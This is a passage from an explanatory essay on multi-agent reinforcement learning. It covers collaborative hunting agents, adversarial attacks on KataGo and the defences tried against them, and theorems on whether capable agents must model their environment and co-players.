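Lions and chimpanzees sometimes hunt in roles, with one animal chasing the prey and another blocking its escape. This seems to require each animal to understand the others' plans. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (Tsutsui, Tanaka et al., 2024) tested whether simple learning agents would hunt in roles too.

One, two or three predators pursued a single prey in a square area for up to 30 seconds. In the most informative condition, the predators accelerated at 80% of the prey's rate, so a lone predator rarely caught it. Each agent learned independently with its own network, which had no memory and took as input the agent's own position and the relative positions and velocities of all the agents. The predators earned reward for a capture, either individually or as a group.

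If predators hunted independently, and one alone succeeded with probability H₁, then n of them would succeed with probability

Hₙ = 1 − (1 − H₁)ⁿ

For example, if one predator alone succeeded 20% of the time, the predicted rate for two would be 36%. The actual rates were much higher than predicted, except when two predators had individual rewards. When two predators shared the reward, one chased the prey while the other waited to block its path. The places the chaser visited had a correlation of 0.65 with those the prey visited, compared with 0.01 for the other predator.

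Tsutsui and colleagues then mapped the networks' last hidden layers with t-SNE and coloured each point by the two predators' distances to the prey. The colours separated clearly when the predators shared rewards, but not when they were rewarded individually. The input did not include the other predator's distance to the prey, so the network must have computed something related to it from the positions.

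The reward could explain this pattern, as with the flag events in capture-the-flag. These hidden layers feed the estimates of future reward, which depend heavily on how close a capture is. When predators share the reward, the estimates depend on the teammate's distance from the prey as well as the agent's own.

The map is weak evidence that the networks encoded only distances. Colouring the points by another quantity, such as the teammate's position two seconds later, might have produced an equally clear pattern. Tsutsui and colleagues did not fit a probe to detect the other agents' goals. They stress that their predators had no explicit mechanism comparable to theory of mind, but the predators could still have implicitly represented what a teammate would do.

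Their hand-written predators are better evidence. One rule checks which predator is closer to the prey and whether that distance is below a threshold. Depending on the result, the first predator chases, takes a shortcut or approaches, and the second either chases or waits near the top or bottom of the area. These rules use only current positions and velocities, and they produced behaviour similar to that of the trained predators. Predators can therefore hunt together in this way without inferring anyone's goals during the hunt.

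The rules still depend on an assumption about the teammate, because waiting near the edge is useful only if the other predator drives the prey there. The researchers also took the waiting points from the trained agents' behaviour. The learned roles may be a convention like those in Hanabi, stored in the weights rather than inferred during play.

Tsutsui and colleagues tested their predators against ten humans who controlled the prey, and larger groups again did better. But a lone predator sometimes behaved oddly against a human, for example by staying in one place. The study did not replace a predator with one from another training run. Such a swap might pair two blockers that each wait for the other to chase, which would show how much each depended on a familiar teammate.

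### The Go exploits

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so a safe strategy exists in principle. A minimax player that took each colour in half of its games would score at least 50% against any opponent, and self-play would find this strategy under ideal conditions. In Wang and colleagues' evaluations, KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, played far better than any human, but an opponent they trained won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it.

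KataGo learns by self-play. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to explore possible continuations. The search uses the same network for the opponent's turns, so the simulated opponent plays like KataGo. Another output of the network predicts the opponent's next move, but KataGo uses this output only to speed up training. The network therefore contains information about the opponent that KataGo does not use when choosing moves.

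The adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. During its search, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, whereas KataGo had no such model of the adversary.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of connected stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and falls only shortly before the capture, often one move before. More search helps, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

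Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo, so part of its success was specific to KataGo. The underlying weakness is more general, since one of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a later network that searched 32 positions per move. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network when the network searched 4,096 positions per move.

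*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on newer networks and tried two others. One trained KataGo against a sequence of adversaries over nine rounds. The other replaced the convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows results for adversaries trained against each system.

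| System | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with ring positions in training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. According to the project summary *Beyond the Board*, the adversary's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. But none of the defences stopped newly trained adversaries, most of which again used rings. The latest network tested was from May 2024, so the tests do not establish how well later versions of KataGo would resist attack.

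### Unusual positions or unknown opponents

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the defeats, because an agent that only plays against copies of itself may never explore certain ways of playing. But the defeats do not show that KataGo lost for lack of an opponent model. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer gives a simpler explanation: rings are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn how to judge them, and its skill with ordinary groups of stones does not carry over well enough.

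The developer's checks support this account. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, the developer describes editing positions one connection or stone at a time and watching which groups KataGo predicted would survive. The large errors appeared only when an added connection closed a ring. He saw the same errors in similar programs, though he says his explanation is not proven. *Go has been un-solved* also blames scarce data, together with convolutional networks, but the transformer's defeats are evidence against the second cause.

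Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The activations differed strongly in a few channels of one layer, and training on ring positions changed the same channels. These results also indicate that the problem lies in how the network evaluates the board.

The first defence is perhaps the best evidence for this reply. KataGo still played only against itself, but starting from different positions was enough for it to defeat the original adversary, without any information about the adversary's habits.

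Even so, the positions an agent learns to judge depend on its opponents. A population with more varied styles might have produced rings early in training. A model of the current opponent could also have helped a player with this blind spot. After several identical defeats, a human would probably start to avoid rings, even without understanding why they were dangerous. KataGo's weights stay fixed between games, so it repeats the mistake, just as the capture-the-flag agents kept to routes that their human opponents had learned.

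An experiment could separate the two explanations by having KataGo's search use the adversary's policy for the opponent's turns, while leaving its evaluation of positions unchanged. If KataGo then avoided the trap, a better opponent model would have been enough to prevent the loss. If it still fell into the trap, the main fault would be in how it evaluates positions.

The coverage explanation works less well for Hanabi. In Go, a ring that the opponent can capture is a danger whoever the opponent is, so a player with perfect judgement of positions would need no opponent model to avoid it. In Hanabi, the same hint in the same position can mean "play" from one partner and "discard" from another, so an agent that has seen the position many times in self-play could still choose the wrong card with a new partner.

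## Whether competence with other agents requires a model of them

Some agents do well by playing safe or by following conventions, so not every game requires information about particular co-players, but their success does not show which games do. Several theorems address a similar question about what an agent alone in its environment must have learned about that environment if it performs well enough. The answer depends on what "well enough" means, and applying it to games with co-players takes extra steps.

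### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. A good regulator minimises the outcome's entropy, making the outcome as predictable as possible.

Conant and Ashby's theorem establishes much less than its title claims. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby interpret this function as a model of the system, but the function can be constant. Suppose closing a valve keeps a cellar dry in any weather. A regulator that always closes the valve is optimal, and its response is a deterministic function of the weather,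 but it contains no information about the weather. Similarly, an agent with one move that beats every opponent could always win without knowing anything about its opponents.

### Adapting to changes in the environment

Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result by requiring more of the agent. They describe the environment as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent observes some of them and makes one decision, and its reward depends on the decision and the variables. They then change the environment, for example by fixing a variable's value, and tell the agent what changed. The agent must decide well without further training, whichever variable changes, even if the change happens only with some known probability.

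If an agent decides optimally after every such change, then for almost all environments of this kind, its decisions determine the causal links between all the variables that influence the reward, as well as their probabilities. If its decisions fall short of the best ones by up to a small amount δ, they determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ.

A simple game shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. A co-player goes left with probability p, which is greater than one half, and the ego agent earns a point for choosing the same side, so it chooses left. Suppose that, with probability q, somebody forces the co-player to go right, and that the ego agent knows q. The co-player then goes left with probability (1 − q)p, and an optimal agent switches to the right once q exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). An observer who sees the agent switch at q = 0.375 can conclude that p is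 0.8. The agent could not have switched at the right point without this information in some form.

Two of the theorem's assumptions matter for games. The best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities, which excludes cases like the valve. The agent's decision must also not affect the variables that determine its reward, as when the ego agent's choice of side does not affect where the co-player goes. In capture-the-flag or Overcooked, almost every action changes what happens next, so the theorem does not cover these games. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to such tasks but do not prove this.

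### Pursuing many goals

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues does cover agents whose actions change their environment. In this case the environment stays the same and the agent's goals vary. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. If the agent's probability of success at every goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its policy determines the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′, with an error of at most

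√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof estimates P from the agent's choices between two incompatible goals. For example, the agent has to try action a in state s 20 times, and must commit in advance to reaching s′ either at most k times or more than k times. If the true probability is 30%, an optimal agent commits to "more than k" for every k up to 5 and to "at most k" from 6 onwards, so the estimate is 6/20, or 30%.

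With goals of up to 101 subgoals and a δ of 10%, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points for a probability of 50% and 1.5 points for a probability of 1%. Because the second error bound is larger than the probability, an agent can meet the theorem's conditions without having learned about rare events. In a game, these would include actions a co-player rarely takes.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

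Unlike probing, which uses activations, this method uses the agent's choices, so it can reveal only information that affects them. Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem does not show how an agent uses the model, for instance whether the agent plans with it.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and see only part of their environment, if δ is below one half. The result holds even for an agent that sees nothing, because the goals in the proof concern the true state of the environment, and an agent can eventually reach them by moving at random, without noticing that it has. It needs to know the probabilities only for its first move, when it commits to one of the two goals. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern the agent's observations instead, even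 an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. An agent with such goals might not have to know what an unseen co-player is doing, as long as the co-player's actions don't affect what the agent later observes.

### Holding the co-players fixed

To apply the 2025 theorem to a game, one can hold the co-players' policies fixed. Suppose there is one co-player, which chooses action b with probability π₂(b | s) when the game is in state s. The ego agent then faces an induced environment with the transition probabilities

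P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

where P describes the rules of the game, meaning how likely each next state is once both players have acted. If the co-player's choices also depend on its memory, the state s has to include that memory, and the ego agent no longer observes the full state.

The theorem now applies to P′, so if the ego agent is competent enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy must determine the induced environment's transition probabilities. In most games the state includes the co-player's position, so P′ includes the probabilities of where the co-player will go next. In this sense, such an agent must have information about what its co-player will do.

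But P′ combines the co-player's policy with the rules of the game, and the agent does not have to separate them. In the extreme case, b never affects s′, so P(s′ | s, a, b) is the same for every b. Since the probabilities π₂(b | s) add up to 1, P′ then equals P whatever the co-player does, and nobody could recover π₂ from even a perfectly accurate model of this environment.

In other cases, one can recover π₂ with knowledge of the rules. Suppose that the ego agent wants to get through a doorway, and that it succeeds 90% of the time if its partner yields and 10% of the time if the partner does not. If its overall success rate is 66%, the partner yields with probability

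π₂(yield) = (0.66 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.7

This calculation requires both success rates, because a partner that always yields at a door that jams 34% of the time would produce the same 66%. An agent that knows only the 66% can still plan its route well, but it has no separate information about its partner.

With more actions and outcomes, one can write the same calculation with matrices. For a given s and a, let p′ be the list of probabilities P′(s′ | s, a), let π be the list of the co-player's action probabilities, and let M be a matrix with one column for each action b, which contains the probabilities P(s′ | s, a, b). Then p′ = Mπ. If the columns are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others, only one π fits, and

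π = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀp′

If the partner can yield by stepping left or right and the state does not record which, two of the columns are identical, so one can recover only the total probability of yielding.

Nearly identical columns also cause problems in practice. If the success rates at the door were 52% and 48% instead of 90% and 10%, a one-percentage-point error in P′ would become a 25-point error in the estimate of how often the partner yields. Even someone who knew the rules exactly might then learn almost nothing about the partner's policy from an agent's fairly accurate model of its induced environment.

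In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a model of the induced environment is also a model of the co-player. Half of the training games in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* were against co-players defined by five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. If the state s is the result of the previous round, the next state consists of the two players' new choices, a and b. The ego agent knows its own choice, a, so P′ is π₂(b | s).

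### Co-players that learn or respond

The derivation assumes that π₂ is fixed. If the partner at the doorway learns to yield only 20% of the time instead of 70%, the ego agent's success rate falls from 66% to 26%, and its old model of the environment is wrong. The theorem of Richens and colleagues then does not apply, because it requires constant transition probabilities.

Enlarging the state may not repair this. If the co-player learns by a fixed rule, including its network's weights in the state makes the transition probabilities constant, but the ego agent usually cannot observe those weights. The theorem also assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, and the agent may have no way to undo what a co-player has learned.

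A co-player with fixed weights can also adapt during a game. In one experiment, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* trained an agent against the simple co-players until it could adjust to each within a 100-round game, then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its tendency to adapt, pushing it to cooperate on unequal terms. The first agent's rule for choosing actions based on past rounds never changed, so the second agent still faced a constant environment, but one whose state included the first agent's memory. If the second agent had assumed that the first cooperated at a fixed rate, it would have missed that its own choices could change that rate.

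When two of these extorting agents then trained against each other, both became more cooperative. Neither agent's environment was constant at this stage, since each was learning in response to the other.

A co-player's choice can even depend directly on the ego agent's policy. Suppose that two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If the ego agent treats the other's policy as fixed, with a probability p of cooperating, it expects 3p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p from defecting, so defecting is better for every p. But an exact copy in the same situation makes the same choice, so the agent actually earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

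Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* to argue that an agent should model itself as part of the world. Their idealised agents have beliefs about whole "universes", which include the agent itself, its co-players and how they all learn. Each agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so it can treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose.

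An agent has a grain of truth if its beliefs give nonzero probability to the true universe. Its predictions then converge to the truth even while its co-players keep learning. This condition is hard to meet because the agent's beliefs must allow for co-players that have beliefs about the agent, including about its beliefs about them, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues construct agents that meet it for all computable universes. They prove that these agents come close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others.

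This shows that accurate mutual prediction is enough for a certain kind of competence, but not that it is necessary. Meulemans and colleagues do argue that ordinary reinforcement learning without a predictive model is insufficient when interests partly conflict, because it improves the policy on past data while the co-players keep changing. The later prisoner's dilemma experiments by an overlapping group of researchers limit this claim. One of their two training methods had no predictive objective and treated other agents as part of the environment, but its agents still learned to cooperate when they trained with a mixed pool of co-players. The prisoner's dilemma has only two actions, however, so the method may not do as well in larger games.

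Another multi-agent result also derives competence from accurate prediction. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) analyses agents that draw a possible opponent strategy at random, weighted by how likely they consider it, and play a best response to it. Its proofs use the fact that small errors in prediction reduce the payoff only slightly. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the predicted probabilities of the opponent's actions differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of 0.05, a best response to the prediction earns at most 0.1 less than a best response to the truth. The converse does not hold, because an agent can choose a best response without predicting the opponent at all.

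### Partners of unknown type

Even when every co-player's policy is fixed, the ego agent may not know which co-player it has. Suppose that a partner is equally likely to be of type A or type B. The ego agent can match A, match B or play safe. Matching the partner's actual type pays 10, matching the other type pays 4, and playing safe pays 8. If the agent gives type A a probability of p, matching A pays on average

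10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

This exceeds 8 only when p is above 2/3. Likewise, matching B is best only when p is below 1/3. Between these values, the agent should play safe.

Before choosing, the agent receives cues about the partner, each of which points to the correct type with a probability of 80%. Each cue for A multiplies the odds of A by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each cue for B divides them by 4. The odds therefore depend only on the lead k, which is the number of cues for A minus the number of cues for B:

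p = 4ᵏ / (1 + 4ᵏ)

| Lead k | Probability of A | Matching A pays | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.5% | 9.91 | Match A |
| 2 | 94.1% | 9.65 | Match A |
| 1 | 80% | 8.80 | Match A |
| 0 | 50% | 7.00 | Play safe |
| −1 | 20% | 5.20 | Match B |

For the final choice, the agent needs to know only whether k is positive, zero or negative, but while cues are still arriving it needs to know more. After three cues, k could be 3 or 1, and both call for matching A. If the fourth cue points to B, a k of 3 falls to 2 and the agent should still match A, but a k of 1 falls to 0 and the agent should play safe. An agent that had stored only "probably A" after three cues could not tell which to do.

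The agent does not always need the exact count either. If only one more cue will come, it can treat all leads of 2 or more alike, because none of them can fall to zero. What an optimal agent must remember about its partner therefore depends on the decisions and evidence still to come.

A probe could not easily distinguish an agent that stores the full count from one that stores only the three classes. After four cues, the best possible probe for the partner's type has an AUC of 96.7% on the full count and 95.7% on the three classes. However, only the agent with the full count could update its belief correctly if more cues arrived.

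An agent may not need any information about its partner to do well at this game. With four cues, an optimal agent earns 9.53 on average, while an agent that ignores the cues and always plays safe earns 8, about 16% less. A theorem that assumes only performance within 20% of the optimum therefore could not show that the agent distinguishes the two types. If the reward for the safe action were 10, even an optimal agent could ignore the cues. If it were 9.9, the agent would need a lead of at least 3 to make trying to match worthwhile. A good alternative reduces the need for information about others. Chen and colleagues explained their fast hiders the same way, although their fitted parabola was weak evidence for it.

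The partner's type can also affect how much the agent earns without affecting what it should do. Suppose that the reward for action a with a partner of type z has the form

r(a, z) = f(a) + g(z)

The same action is then best with every partner, and an optimal agent can forget the partner's type, even if a good partner doubles its payoff. The best action can also be the same for all types when the payoffs lack this exact form. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a one-off defection earns 1 + p more than cooperation, where p is the co-player's probability of cooperating, so defecting is better whatever the value of p.

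Mon-Williams and colleagues designed their version of Overcooked so that the best policy would depend on the partner's abilities, a condition they call collaborative pressure. They found that partner speed was least decodable in the agent that could not choose its partner's job. This fits the idea that collaborative pressure leads agents to represent their partners, although the way that agent's games ran may also explain the result.

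Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a general theorem about when an agent must remember such distinctions. It concerns agents that see only part of their environment and have to bet on what will happen next. Consider two game histories that end with the same observation. After one of them, soup will arrive within ten steps with a probability of 90%, and after the other with a probability of only 10%. If the agent's memory is identical after both, it has to bet the same way in both, and it wins half of the time on average. An agent that can tell the histories apart wins 90% of the time, so the forgetful agent loses 44% of what it could have won. In general, the average loss is at least

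q · 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

where γ is how far the probabilities are from 50% (here 0.4), and q is how often the agent faces such a bet on two histories that its memory does not distinguish. An agent that loses only 5% on average can therefore confuse histories like these in at most about 11% of cases.

Nayebi's environments contain no co-players, but a partner with a fixed policy and an unknown type is a hidden part of the induced environment. The theorem therefore applies to partner types, and a corollary covers any hidden condition that changes which bet is right. Nayebi also states the main limit of such results: they do not imply that an agent distinguishes situations its tasks never test. An agent in Overcooked earns reward for delivering soup rather than for betting on when it will arrive, and only some of its choices depend on such a prediction.

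### Beliefs about beliefs

In the examples so far, the ego agent needs to know what its partner is like or what it will do, but not what its partner believes. In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced the interactive POMDP, a formal model for games in which beliefs matter. In an ordinary POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, a single agent cannot see the full state. The agent can act optimally by keeping a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. In the interactive version, the ego agent is also uncertain about the other agent's belief.

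A level-0 belief is a distribution over the states of the game. A level-1 belief is a distribution over combinations of a game state and a model of the co-player, which consists of the co-player's level-0 belief, its rewards and what it can observe. In a level-2 belief, the modelled co-player has a level-1 belief, and so on. After each step, the ego agent has to work out what the co-player would have done and seen under each model it considers possible, and how the co-player's belief would have changed. The number of cases grows quickly with each level. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses statistical techniques and approximate solutions to keep this recursive reasoning computable.

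Suppose the partner in the matching game is also unsure about the ego agent's type, and plays safe until it is more than two thirds certain. To predict whether the partner will play safe, the ego agent has to know the lead in the cues the partner has received. It needs to keep a second count alongside its own if it can see these cues, or a probability for each possible count if it cannot.

An agent could do all this without representing the count as its partner's belief. As long as the partner's policy is fixed, the count is a hidden variable that affects what happens next, and the agent can learn from experience that partners tend to commit after certain cues. This holds however sophisticated the partner's reasoning is, because a fixed policy amounts to a rule that turns past observations into actions.

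Nested beliefs are more useful when the agent has no such experience. If it meets a new kind of co-player that has missed an important event, it can predict the co-player's mistake by working out what the co-player must still believe. Nested beliefs also matter for deliberate deception, where an agent acts to change what another player believes. But a poker player can bluff without considering its opponent's beliefs during the game if it follows a minimax strategy, which includes bluffs.

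*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines whether theory of mind is necessary only when game theory provides no usable solution, or whether a situation can be so complex that theory of mind is worth the effort even though a solution exists in principle. It proposes a causal model of conflict for determining when theory of mind is necessary, sufficient or merely helpful.

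### Do varied co-players make a model necessary?

The best argument that a model is necessary treats new co-players as changes to the environment. Replacing a partner changes π₂ but not the rules P. Suppose the ego agent at the doorway learns that its new partner always yields. It cannot work out from its 66% success rate with the old partner that it will now get through 90% of the time. For that, it must know how yielding affects its chances. An agent that makes good decisions with every possible partner would therefore have to know what its partners' actions do, separately from how often any particular partner takes them.

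This is close to Richens and Everitt's theorem, which also requires good decisions after every change. In their theorem, somebody tells the agent what has changed. They point out that adapting to unannounced changes is at least as hard, so it requires at least the same knowledge. In a game with an unfamiliar partner, the agent would also have to find out what the partner is like, and Nayebi's theorem shows that it must then remember the differences that affect its bets.

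Richens and colleagues note that an agent pursuing many goals in one environment does not have to represent which of two simultaneous events causes the other, whereas an agent that adapts to changes in the environment does. With a single familiar partner, the ego agent may never need to represent whether the partner steps aside because the door opens or the door opens because the partner steps aside. If a new partner stands still, whether the agent will get through depends on which event causes the other.

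The argument has several gaps. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable that influences its reward, but replacing the partner changes only the partner's actions. Training partners also vary much less than the theorem requires. In Overcooked, for example, they differed only in their pace. The theorem also excludes tasks in which the agent's own actions affect the variables behind its reward, as almost all of the agents' actions in these games do.

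The 2025 theorem does not fill these gaps, because it requires competence at many different goals. Agents for capture-the-flag, Dota 2 and Overcooked each learn to pursue one objective, so however well they play, the theorem does not imply that their policies contain a model of the induced environment, let alone of their co-players. The theorem might apply to an agent trained to follow many instructions, such as "reach the tower after your teammate has left it", in a game with fixed co-players.

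A further objection concerns what counts as a model of another agent. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind tests for language models, separates predicting other agents from adapting to them, and notes that an agent does not necessarily need a model of others to have a policy. Even an agent that must remember something about its partner may not represent it as a fact about the partner. A partner that takes twice as long to cook and a stove that takes twice as long to heat could produce nearly the same induced environment. Nayebi's theorem requires the agent to distinguish slow kitchens from fast ones if the difference affects its bets, but does not require it to attribute the delay to the partner rather than the stove.

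The difference matters when partners and kitchens come in new combinations. An agent that meets 20 partners in 30 kitchens faces 600 induced environments. It could learn each of them separately, or learn 20 facts about partners and 30 about kitchens and combine them. The second way requires much less memory, so training may favour it, but it is not necessary, since a large enough network could store all 600.

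To tell which way an agent uses, an experimenter could leave some combinations of partner and kitchen out of training. The agent would first play with a partner in a familiar kitchen, then move with that partner to a kitchen where the two had never played together, keeping its hidden state. If it gave the partner the right job from the first step, it may have carried over something about the partner that did not depend on the old kitchen, or it may have relied only on what usually works in the new one. A control game, in which a different partner takes over at the moment of the move, would distinguish these explanations.
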